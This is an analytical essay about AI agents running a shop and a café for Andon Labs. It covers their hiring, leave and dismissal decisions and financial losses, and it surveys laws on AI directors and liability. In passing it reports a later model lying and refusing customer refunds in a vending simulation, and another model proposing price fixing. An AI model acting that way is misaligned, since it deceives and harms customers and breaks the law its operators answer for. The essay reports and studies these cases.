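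Mona was a soft negotiator. Mona offered one barista more pay than the candidate had asked for, and agreed when other baristas emailed before their first day to ask for a raise, according to 虎嗅网's *好想让AI 来取代我的老板，立刻，马上* (2026). This article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, whose title means roughly "I'd love AI to replace my boss, right now", is the fullest account of both businesses.

The most informative hiring case came in the summer, when Luna had a vacancy. One applicant had missed the first interview and submitted a résumé that ran more than 15 jobs together in a single block of text. Luna favoured hiring this person anyway. Andon Labs then replayed the situation 21 times with various models, and they recommended hiring every time. In 15 runs, the model took the jumbled résumé as a sign of wide experience.

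According to TechFeed's Japanese summary of an article from The Decoder, the models proposed checking references first in 18 of 21 runs when Andon Labs reminded them of the trouble with the previous employee. Luna failed to reach any of the people the applicant had listed, but it still arranged a paid trial shift and recommended hiring again. In the replays, 17 of 21 runs did the same. Andon Labs finally insisted on at least one successful reference check, and the applicant didn't get the job.

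Nobody knows whether Luna was wrong, since the applicant might have turned out well. But it is worrying that a check most employers would consider routine had to come from outside, and that a failed check made so little difference. The models' unanimity is also worrying, because a second AI model would have given the same opinion in this case, whereas a second human manager might have disagreed.

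### Leave, lateness and a month without a day off

In about four months, Luna and Mona received 26 requests for time off and approved all of them. Employees arrived late 27 times, and neither agent issued a formal warning. TechFeed gives these figures for the two businesses together, while 虎嗅网 attributes all the late arrivals to Luna's shop. Both outlets relay counts from Andon Labs, which ran the businesses and kept the records.

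One of the 26 requests came from a shop employee who wanted to attend a friend's graduation the next day. Luna asked the other employees to swap shifts, but none could. The employee then offered to work after all, but Luna insisted that they take the day off, and the shop stayed closed.

Another time, an employee wrote to say they would be half an hour late, then stopped answering. The shop opened an hour and a half late. Luna's reply amounted to "don't worry, stay safe".

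Another employee wanted to work every day in May to save for a car. Luna asked a few questions and agreed. People at Andon Labs made it withdraw the approval. 虎嗅网 writes that local law forbids more than seven working days in a row. TechFeed says more cautiously that the schedule might have broken California labour law and that a seventh consecutive day can entitle the employee to extra pay. Either way, Luna had missed a legal risk to its company.

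Andon Labs also replayed this case 21 times. In about two thirds of the runs the model refused the request, but the stated reason was that the employee would get too tired. A considerate human boss might give the same reason, and it is a good one, but the law applies however tired the employee is. An employee who replied that they felt fine and really needed the car might have persuaded some of those models to agree.

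Calling both cases lenient obscures how much they differ. Many good bosses would let someone go to a graduation, at least in a shop where closing for a day costs little. The month of shifts was different, because labour law exists partly to stop people from agreeing to things that harm them. Luna gave both employees at least what they asked for, and seems to have treated that as all a good employer has to do.

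Luna was generous but disorganised. The day after the shop opened, it lost the staff rota and emailed every employee to ask whether somebody could come in.

### The first dismissal

In July, Luna became the first AI boss to dismiss a human employee, as far as Andon Labs knows. Perrigo (2026) reported the dismissal in TIME on 14 August, in *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One*. The employee had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. The shop opened 68 minutes late on one of those shifts because nobody else was on duty.

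Luna had written a staff handbook six days before hiring this person. It called for a formal written warning after three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days and allowed dismissal for further lateness. The employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. At that rate, the third late arrival comes on average by about the fourth shift, so Luna should have issued the warning within the first few weeks. Instead, it logged only six of the 17 late arrivals.

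The reason was that the handbook had dropped out of Luna's working memory, much as CEO-Bench's agents lose whatever they haven't put in their notes. Luna had written the rule down but didn't look it up.

The dismissal then took five steps:

1. Someone at Andon Labs told Luna to do "a deep memory search" for its guidelines and to consider whether the employee was "really the right fit".
2. Luna found the handbook and recommended a verbal warning.
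3. The staff at Andon Labs replied that they had already held several formal talks with the employee, including a written warning.
4. Luna gathered the rest of the record, which included ignored instructions, unanswered messages and $23 of snacks bought on the company card after an earlier reprimand. It recommended dismissal, and as an alternative offered a final written warning with a two-week improvement plan.
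5. Luna suggested that a person hold a short, respectful conversation with the employee and thank them for their work. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

The warning in step 2 was the correct response given the information Luna had, although several news reports present it as another sign of weakness. A sensible handbook wouldn't allow a boss to go straight from "don't worry" to dismissal, and Luna had no information about the earlier warnings because people had given them in person.

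The AI kept telling the dismissed employee that lateness was fine while also holding formal talks about it. An employee who believes such reassurances can lose a job without having understood that it was at risk. A stricter boss would have issued a warning in the first month, which would have been less pleasant but probably fairer.

The accounts conflict on whether Luna had already given warnings. The Next Web and Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* both report that Luna had given escalating warnings and arranged extra training for months. That is hard to reconcile with the more detailed accounts, in which Luna first recommended a verbal warning and there had been 27 late arrivals with no formal warning. The more detailed accounts are more believable, though Luna may have sent informal reminders that some reporters counted as warnings.

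Whether the AI, Luna, "fired" anybody depends on how much of the decision has to be its own. People at Andon Labs raised the question, supplied the decisive fact, reviewed Luna's answer and delivered the news. Luna weighed the record and made the recommendation, which in an ordinary company is closer to a personnel adviser's work than a boss's.

### What the leniency cost

Luna's account started with $100,000 and held $61,186 five months later, in August, according to 凤凰网's *全球首例：人类员工因23个班次迟到17次被“AI老板”开除* (2026), a Chinese report based on the TIME article. The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?* reports that the shop was "down $62k" after four months, but it seems to have mistaken the roughly $62,000 that Schäfer says was left for the amount lost.

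Lukas Petersson, who runs Andon Labs, thinks lenient management and poor business judgement may both have contributed to the loss. The published figures suggest that leniency can explain only a little of it. In about four months the shop sold 800 products for around $25,000 in total, or roughly $210 a day. Closing for the graduation cost about $210 in sales, and less in profit, because the shop kept the unsold goods.

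Late arrivals also cost the shop little. If all 27 delayed opening by a full hour, which is surely an exaggeration, the lost sales would come to about $700, assuming the shop normally opens for eight hours a day. LobsterBlog's *The Leniency Was the Leash* (2026) mentions seven short-notice absences that left the shop closed, though the newsletter presents itself as the work of an AI agent and so needs some caution. Seven lost days would add only about $1,500, against a fall of nearly $39,000 in the balance.

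Rent and computing cost far more. The lease is $7,500 a month, so four months' rent exceeded the shop's total revenue. Luna's use of Anthropic's models cost about another $26,000, or roughly $78,000 a year. A shop might pay a human manager a similar amount, and a human could also have served customers.

The real loss was probably larger than the account shows. The initial $100,000 plus $25,000 in sales, minus $30,000 in rent and $26,000 for computing, leaves $69,000. That is only about $7,000 more than the reported balance, and the difference would have to cover all the stock, fittings and wages. Two full-time employees at $20 an hour would cost about $27,000 over the same period, so Andon Labs must have paid some of these bills from other funds.

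Luna also made poor decisions about prices and stock. It priced one book at $48 although the label underneath showed $25, and it reordered products that weren't selling. It ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put the 999 spares up for sale.

Mona's café had a similar start. PC Gamer reports that it made $5,700 in sales between opening in mid-April and early May. By mid-May, most of its starting budget of more than $21,000 was gone. Some of that went on one-time costs such as equipment, so these early figures may be worse than what followed.

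Mona spent some of the rest on food that nobody could use. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' account of how Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, until they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches because the fresh tomatoes were going off. On some days it forgot to order bread, so the café had no sandwiches.

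The employees gained time off, forgiveness for being late and, at the café, better pay than they had asked for. Most of these gains were inexpensive. The pay may have cost more than the rest, but Andon Labs' published figures don't show how much it added. The business lost its money mainly on high fixed costs and bad buying. Even if Luna had been stricter, the shop's sales would not have covered the rent.

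### What employees said and what they did

An employee of the shop told Pirate Wires (2026), "It's the easiest job I've ever had", and described the boss as "a damn near non-entity". The dismissal hadn't unsettled the employee, who had found the former colleague unreliable and odd to work with. The employee was more concerned that the shop wasn't making money.

Ynetnews, by contrast, reports that employees found working under an algorithm "nauseating" and "disgusting". It doesn't name them or quote a full sentence, so readers can't easily tell who objected to what. Both reports could be accurate, since a person can find a job easy but find working for an algorithm repellent. Felix Carson, one of Luna's first hires, told reporters that the experience was interesting and the boss notably friendly, but that a human would have got the permit for the awning and the shop sign long ago.

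Three or four people who chose to work for an AI laboratory's experiment can't represent employees in general. Surveys reach far more people, but most respondents haven't experienced what they are asked about. The 29 percent in Bitkom's survey who thought AI could replace their boss were giving an opinion about their boss as much as about AI. Someone with a bad manager may well say yes without wanting to report to Luna.

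The employees' actions are better evidence, and they suggest that neither agent had much authority. Luna originally instructed the staff not to use price tags, so that customers would have to telephone it for prices. The staff ignored the instruction and labelled the goods themselves, though Luna still set the prices. Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?* reports that in Stockholm the barista Kajetan Grzelczak displayed Mona's useless purchases as a "wall of shame".

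In both cases the employees were right, and the business benefited. A good human boss would want staff to speak up about a bad instruction. But few people would put their boss's mistakes on display beside the till unless they were sure the boss wouldn't mind or didn't matter.

Without a comparable shop under a human manager, nobody can say whether Luna's leniency caused any of the lateness. If the counts overlap, one person was responsible for up to 17 of the 27 late arrivals. The dates could help Andon Labs narrow down the cause. An increase from month to month after a punctual April would suggest that employees stopped bothering once they saw that nothing happened. If the lateness was constant from the first week, Luna may have hired somebody who was always late.

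### Would a human have managed better?

Petersson believes that a human manager "would have fired this person much earlier". That is plausible, since the employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts, but it is still a guess because neither trial included a matched business under a human manager.

The replays compare AI models only with one another. For the dismissal, Andon Labs gave the same case to seven models, three times each:

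| Case | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Let an employee work every day in May | 21 | about two thirds refused |
| Hire the applicant with the jumbled résumé | 21 | all recommended hiring |
| Same applicant, after a reminder of earlier trouble | 21 | 18 wanted references first |
| Same applicant, after no referee could be reached | 21 | 17 still recommended hiring |
| Dismiss the late employee | 21 | four models recommended it every time |

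The more capable models were generally more likely to recommend dismissal. GPT-5.6 Terra was an exception and never recommended it, and Andon Labs doesn't explain why. GPT-4o, an old model with a reputation for telling users what they want to hear, chose dismissal in only 20 percent of its runs.

In the last row, the final warning and two-week plan that Luna offered as an alternative to dismissal was also a defensible choice, especially for an employee whose boss had spent weeks excusing the lateness. Recommending dismissal is therefore not clear evidence of competence. The question was also leading, since an employee whose manager asks whether they are "really the right fit" is usually in trouble already. Andon Labs could ask the models the same question about a punctual employee with an ordinary record. If some of them recommended dismissal there as well, it would seem more likely that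 they were just following the manager's lead in the real case.

The cases already exist as text, so Andon Labs could easily show the same files to fifty experienced shop managers and ask them the same questions for comparison. The managers would probably disagree about the applicant with the jumbled résumé. I expect most would spot the problem with a month of unbroken shifts, but some human managers break labour law too, and it would be useful to know how many.

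Luna's mildness may also be specific to one generation of models. Andon Labs says Anthropic left some training on business skills and on resisting hostile agents out of Opus 4.8 (Novak, 2026, *AI Will Make a Perfect CEO One Day*). Its successor, Opus 5, made more money in the simulated vending business, but it also lied and refused to pay refunds. Nobody has reported how Opus 5 treats employees, but given how it treated customers, it might be less forgiving than Luna about a missed shift.

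Models of the same generation also seem to differ. LobsterBlog reports that when the interests of staff and business conflicted in Andon Labs' tests, GLM 5.2 sided with the employee 63 percent of the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol sided with the business 74 percent. If those figures are right, a company that switches AI suppliers could suddenly change how all its AI managers handle such conflicts.

Petersson told TIME that developers are training models to pursue goals more ruthlessly, and that if such models can also fire people, "maybe this is a future humans don't want to live in".

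### When software judges people's work

AI can also affect employees without being their manager, by checking or grading their work. On Wikipedia, automated programs called bots have reviewed volunteer editors' changes for years. An article from the University of Colorado Boulder (2026) describes Thatcher's research on how editors dealt with a bot that judged their contributions.

When the bot made mistakes, editors pushed for changes. Over time its error rate fell, and the editors gained better ways to review its work and a formal say in its decisions. Thatcher concludes that the most successful organisations will be the ones that let employees challenge and correct such systems.

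The Wikipedia history is good evidence that people can improve a bot that judges them. The conclusion about successful organisations is a prediction, and workplaces differ from Wikipedia. Volunteers can complain because they have no wages to lose, and if a bot wrongly removes a paragraph, somebody can put it back. An employee whose boss is also the judge risks more by objecting, and a lost job is much harder to restore.

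Andon Market's price tags were a small example of the same kind of correction. The staff could overrule Luna safely because Andon Labs guaranteed their pay. In a company that had replaced its line managers to save money, employees would need some other protection, such as a named person who can reverse the AI's decisions and has time to read complaints.

*AI at Work, Algorithmic Bosses, and the Ambivalence of Automation* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2025) calls for technology that serves workers as well as their managers. Luna shows why this matters. It had access to security cameras, messages and shift records, and it was harmless partly because it forgot what they contained. A better memory would have let it issue a fair warning in the first month, but also log every minute anyone spent away from the till.

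### Trust and example

Many people would say that all this misses what makes a good boss. Employees work hard for someone they trust, and they take their standards from what that person does. A manager who arrives at eight can reasonably ask others to do the same. Luna doesn't have to get to work on time, so its opinion on punctuality carries less weight.

The graduation is a practical example of this. When nobody could swap shifts, Luna could either refuse the day off or close the shop. A human manager could also have covered the shift. That would have kept the shop open, and the employee would probably have remembered it the next time the manager needed a favour.

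Employees also need to trust that a boss will remember its promises about pay, shifts and what will happen if they make a mistake. Luna lost track of rules it had written itself. More memory may fix that. But people often judge leaders by what they are willing to give up, and it is less clear whether any technical improvement would give an AI something to lose alongside its staff.

Plenty of human bosses manage people badly. They arrive late, promote their friends, forget their promises and snap at people when they've slept badly. An employee with a boss like that might gladly switch to a polite AI agent that approves every leave request. It is therefore fairer to compare an AI boss with the managers people actually have than with the best one they can remember.

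Fairness is the most promising part of this reply, although Luna isn't a good example of it. Luna ruled out favouritism over leave by approving all 26 requests, but treating punctual and unpunctual employees alike is unfair to whoever has to open the shop. The better argument is that an AI manager's fairness can be tested. Andon Labs could replay the dismissal a hundred times with the employee's name, age or sex changed and count how often the decision changed. This wouldn't work with a human manager, who would remember the case from the first time.

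There is less support for the claim that an AI boss is always available. In June, two visitors from a Boston hospital tried to buy mugs at Andon Market while Luna was offline. The employee on duty couldn't take their money because nobody had authorised any form of payment without Luna. The purchase took about two weeks of emails, and the mugs arrived broken. Mona, by contrast, often messaged baristas outside working hours. A few lines of code could fix this by holding each message until the next shift.

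The trials at Andon Market and Andon Café can't settle whether employees would trust an AI boss, because the employees there didn't have to. A human company backed their wages, and anyone with a serious problem could turn to its people, so they could treat Luna as a non-entity and Mona's shopping as a joke.

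## Authority and responsibility: whether an AI may hold the post

Luna could run its shop because Andon Labs took legal responsibility for it. Besides skill, a boss has the legal power to bind the company, duties to the company, and liability for losses if they breach those duties. An AI can exercise that power in practice, but software isn't a legal person, so it can't owe duties or pay damages. The duties and liability remain with the people who put it in charge.

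### An AI signs a ruinous contract

Suppose a software company has $1 million in the bank, and its human chief executive lets an AI agent buy server capacity without asking anyone. The agent signs a three-year contract at $60,000 a month. Two months later most of the customers leave. The company no longer needs the servers, but it has committed to paying $2.16 million.

The company almost certainly has to honour the contract, because the supplier was dealing with the company through the agent. Most US states, including Delaware, have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which allows two programs to form a contract even if no human looked at the terms. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia took a similar view of a chatbot that had misinformed an Air Canada passenger about bereavement fares. The airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions,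 but the tribunal ordered the airline to pay.

An internal spending limit might not help the company either. Omnilex's *Federal Act on the Amendment of the Swiss Civil Code*, an English text of the Swiss Code of Obligations, allows human representatives to perform any legal act consistent with the company's purpose. Limits on their authority generally have no effect against outsiders who act in good faith. A supplier who received the contract with the chief executive's digital signature would probably rely on that rule.

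Under the Swiss code, directors and other managers owe the company a duty to act with all due diligence and to safeguard its interests in good faith. The chief executive still owes that duty when the agent does the buying, and fulfils it by choosing a suitable agent, giving it clear instructions and checking its work.

Article 754 of the code makes directors and managers liable to the company, its shareholders and its creditors for losses they cause by intentionally or negligently breaching their duties. A director or manager who properly delegates a task to another officer of the company escapes liability by proving that they selected, instructed and supervised that officer with due care.

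That defence was written for delegation to an officer, and software is not an officer. A Swiss court might apply the same test by analogy, or it might treat the agent as a tool and the contract as the chief executive's own act. Much the same evidence would be useful in either case. A $50,000 cap per contract, a month of trial purchases and a weekly review would help the chief executive, but unlimited signing power with no alerts would not.

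Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, is more lenient with directors. Under the business judgment presumption, its courts don't second-guess an informed decision made in good faith just because it turned out badly. A Delaware company can also exempt its directors in advance from paying it damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith. The owners of such a company would probably bear the loss from the server contract.

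### Who may be a director

| Place | Who may sit on the board |
|---|---|
| Delaware | Natural persons (human beings) only |
| Germany, stock corporation | On the management board, natural persons with full legal capacity only |
| United Kingdom | At least one natural person; companies may serve as well |
| Switzerland | In effect individuals only, since the register does not accept legal entities |

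Section 141(b) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* requires each director to be "a natural person". California and Nevada have the same requirement, according to *Why Your Next Director Might Not Be An LLC*, a post on a blog about Californian company law.

Germany's rule, in juris' *AktG*, the official translation of the Stock Corporation Act, comes closest to settling whether an AI may be chief executive. A German stock corporation's supervisory board appoints a management board, which runs the company "on its own responsibility" and whose members must be human. The chief executive normally chairs the management board, and so must be human too.

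Swiss law reaches a similar result less directly. The Code of Obligations requires a board of one or more members. A company that holds shares cannot be a member, but its representatives can be elected. The *Handelsregisterverordnung*, the ordinance on the commercial register, bars all legal entities from being registered as board members or authorised signatories. Neither text mentions software, but an individual's entry must include a surname, a first name, a nationality or place of origin, and a place of residence, and Luna has at most one of these.

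Britain is the most permissive of the four. The *Companies Act 2006* requires only that at least one director be a natural person, and its explanatory notes confirm that the others can be any legal person. A company that ignores an official direction to appoint a human commits an offence, as does every officer at fault.

An AI's owner could set up a company, make it a director of a second company, and let the AI decide how the first company votes, but both companies would still need a human director. In 2015 Parliament also passed a stricter rule that would require all directors to be natural persons, with exceptions. The *Small Business, Enterprise and Employment Act 2015 (Commencement No. 8) Regulations 2024* brought into force only the power to make those exceptions. *Directors disqualification and corporate directors*, a guide by the law firm Gateley, describes the rule as not yet in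 force and explains that under it a company could serve as a director only if all its own directors were human. Software can't be a director with or without the stricter rule. Since 18 November 2025, directors have also had to verify their identity, according to HSF Kramer's *UK Government updates ECCTA implementation timeline*.

These rules all apply to companies with boards. US rules for limited liability companies are looser. The American law professor Shawn Bayern has argued since 2014 that they would let a founder write an operating agreement that binds the company to follow a program's decisions, and then withdraw. Other scholars doubt that courts would accept this. If Skyfall AI buys an ordinary Delaware corporation for its experiment, that corporation will need human directors whatever the AI does.

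### What a board can hand to software

Director and chief executive are separate legal positions, although one person often holds both. Section 142 of the Delaware statute lets a company define its officers' titles and duties in its bylaws or by a board resolution, and it doesn't require officers to be natural persons. But its wording implies that an officer can sign documents, resign and die. A Delaware board that named an AI chief executive would be testing whether the statute allows it. A cautious board would give a human the title and have the AI do the work.

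The board couldn't step back completely, because section 141(a) requires the company's business to be managed "by or under the direction of" the board. The directors can pass most of their powers to committees, but only directors can sit on those committees, so an AI can't. The company's certificate of incorporation can transfer the board's powers, but only to another "person or persons".

Section 141(e) protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees, board committees and outside experts whom the company chose with reasonable care. The protection clearly applies if the finance chief checks an AI's forecast and presents it, but it's less clear whether it applies if the AI sends the forecast straight to the board, because the AI is neither an employee nor an expert "person". Directors who want to be sure of the protection therefore have a reason to have a human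 check and present the AI's reports.

Swiss law draws the most explicit line. Most Swiss boards delegate the management of the company, according to kmu.admin.ch's *Obligations of the board of directors*, a government guide for smaller firms. But they can't give away these duties under Article 716a of the Code of Obligations:

- overall management of the company and the directives it needs
- the company's organisation
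- the design of its accounting, financial control and financial planning
- appointing, dismissing and supervising the managers
- the annual report and the general meeting of shareholders
- applying for a debt moratorium, and notifying the court if debts exceed assets

A listed company's board must also prepare the report on pay. The company may delegate management only to natural persons, so its chief executive cannot be an AI.

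An unlisted Swiss firm has more freedom to delegate. Its board could let an agent set prices, buy advertising and sign supply contracts up to a limit, which is most of what the agents do at NovaMind. Software could also draft the annual report or calculate whether the company is still solvent, but the directors would have to read the calculation and decide. If they approved every draft unread, they would comply with the rule in form but neglect the supervision it is meant to ensure, and they would risk liability under Article 754.

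In CEO-Bench, bankruptcy ends the run, and the AI has no duty to notify a court. A real boss whose company is failing has to stop at the right moment and report it, even if one more month of advertising might save the business. In Germany, anyone convicted of intentionally failing to file for insolvency cannot serve on a management board for five years.

### Rules for software that manages staff

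Employment law already applies to a company whatever software it uses. If people at Andon Labs hadn't reversed Luna's approval of a month of unbroken shifts, the company would have been responsible for any breach of California's working-hours rules. Newer laws add requirements for the software itself.

The EU's AI Act classifies several uses of AI at work as high-risk. ActuIA's *HR Tools and Artificial Intelligence* lists recruitment, selection, promotion, contract termination, task allocation and performance monitoring. An employer may still use such a system, but must tell the workers affected and assign competent people to oversee it.

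As of December 2026, these duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but on 16 June the European Parliament voted 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, for amendments that postpone them, as its *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) records. The amendments came into force in July and moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The high-risk rules will then cover hiring software used by employers in the EU, and Mona's hiring of baristas would be a clear case for them.

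Some protections apply in the meantime. Since February 2025 the AI Act has banned systems that infer employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The EU's data protection regulation has given people a qualified right since 2018 not to face significant decisions that a machine makes alone. Switzerland, which isn't in the EU, has a weaker rule in its own data protection act, which usually lets people ask for a human to review such a decision.

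The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 is stricter but covers fewer people. It applies to those who work through digital platforms, such as food couriers and ride-hailing drivers, and requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account or contract. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write this into national law, so a courier's legal protection depends partly on whether their country met the deadline.

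Luna's dismissal of the late employee shows that the effect of the directive's rule depends heavily on what it means to "take" a decision. If the rule applied to shops, the review by people at Andon Labs would probably satisfy it. A supervisor who clicks "approve" on two hundred account closures a day might also satisfy it, at least formally.

California nearly adopted a similar rule for ordinary employers. In September 2025 its legislature passed Senate Bill 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which would have barred employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, objecting that its restrictions were too broad. Illinois has a narrower law, in force since 1 January 2026, that prohibits employers from using AI in ways that discriminate, including in dismissals, but still allows a machine to make the decision.

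### If the AI were good enough

The law could change, and people who run companies disagree about whether it should.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the economist Tyler Cowen in an interview published in November 2025 that it would be to his shame if OpenAI weren't the first big company with an AI chief executive. In July 2026, Sam Pasupalak of Skyfall AI was aiming for a fully automated enterprise. The best argument on their side is that if an AI made better decisions than the available humans, keeping a human in the post would mean more bankruptcies, more lost jobs and worse products. A human who had to approve everything would also slow the company down for no gain. Owners may already appoint an incompetent relative, so it seems odd to forbid them to appoint a capable AI.

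In a Note in the *Hastings Law Journal*, Daeenabi makes a related argument that companies should be allowed to choose human, corporate or AI directors. American business law generally lets owners arrange their affairs by contract, and the requirement that directors be human is an exception that exists largely for historical reasons. Giving companies the option is easier to defend than a general handover to AI, since investors who dislike the idea can buy shares elsewhere. Employees and suppliers didn't choose the board, however, and can't always leave so easily.

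A famous statement of the opposite view, attributed to a 1979 IBM training manual, is that a computer must never make a management decision because nobody can hold it accountable. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, argued in November 2025 that even AI far more capable than people should remain under human control, though he was writing about AI in general, not company posts. I find the practical argument for human control stronger than the one about blame. A company that lets an AI run everything for five years will lose the people who understand how the company works. If the AI then starts to fail, or pursues something the owners don't want, nobody will be left who could take over at short notice.

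Others would let an AI make decisions while humans answer for them. NetDragon, a Chinese games company, named an AI called Tang Yu as rotating chief executive of a subsidiary in August 2022, and its chairman, Liu Dejian, called AI the future of corporate management. NetDragon kept its human directors. Mudassir and colleagues came to a milder form of this view in September 2024, after their car-company experiment. The arrangement is attractive because a company gets most of the benefit of the AI's skill and still has somebody whom owners can question and courts can hold to account.

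The weakness is that the human may become a figurehead. Someone without the time or ability to follow the AI's reasoning takes the blame for decisions they had no real chance to stop. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact in a crash.

### Could owners and insurers bear the liability?

A premise of the IBM argument is that accountability needs a human in the post. One reply is that injured parties mostly want money, and owners and insurers have more of it than chief executives do. The law already largely works this way. Companies buy insurance for their directors, and section 142(c) of the Delaware statute lets a company use a bond under which a third party pays if an officer proves dishonest. An AI's owner could buy something similar.

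Making the owners alone responsible isn't enough, because they normally risk only what they have invested. In the server case, the company has at most $1 million to pay for a $2.16 million contract. The supplier could lose more than half of what it is owed, less whatever it earns by renting the servers to someone else, and the owners normally wouldn't have to cover the loss.

A legislature could change that by making owners who appoint an AI personally liable. Germany has a similar rule for limited companies. Under *§ 6 Directors*, a translated section of the act on such companies, shareholders who knowingly or with gross negligence let an ineligible person manage the business must compensate the company for damage from that person's breaches of duty. It is doubtful that "person" could include software, but the same idea could easily be applied to AI. Such a rule would frighten small investors,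 so it might have to cover only those who control the company.

Insurance would spread the loss better, provided that the failures are independent. If 1,000 companies each had a 1 percent chance a year of a $2 million loss caused by their AI, the insurer would expect ten claims a year, or $20 million, and could cover them by charging each company a little over $20,000. But if all 1,000 companies used the same model, one flaw could hit all of them in the same month, and the claims would reach $2 billion. Even different models may share a mistake, as their unanimous support for Luna's doubtful applicant suggests. Human chief executives also make shared mistakes, as banking crises show, but one person doesn't usually run so many companies.

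Money also doesn't cover everything people mean by accountability. Insurers generally won't pay for deliberate crimes, and a fine paid by an insurer would deter nobody. A human boss who fixes prices risks prison, but Fable 5 had nothing of its own at stake when it proposed price fixing in the vending simulation. Penalties would have to deter the people who deploy the AI, who could lose their money or their right to run companies if they deployed it carelessly.

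Removal from office is easier to imagine. Regulators could bar a model after a serious failure, as German law bars convicted managers, and the ban would remove every copy from every company at once. But the developer could release a slightly different version under a new name the next day, so regulators would need a way to decide how different a model must be to fall outside the ban.

So accountability requires humans somewhere, but the argument doesn't show that one of them has to be chief executive. A human board could be accountable instead, or a controlling owner with real liability. They would need enough information and time to step in before the loss. In the server case, a rule requiring a director to approve any commitment above $50,000 would have put the contract in front of someone who could ask what would happen if the customers left.
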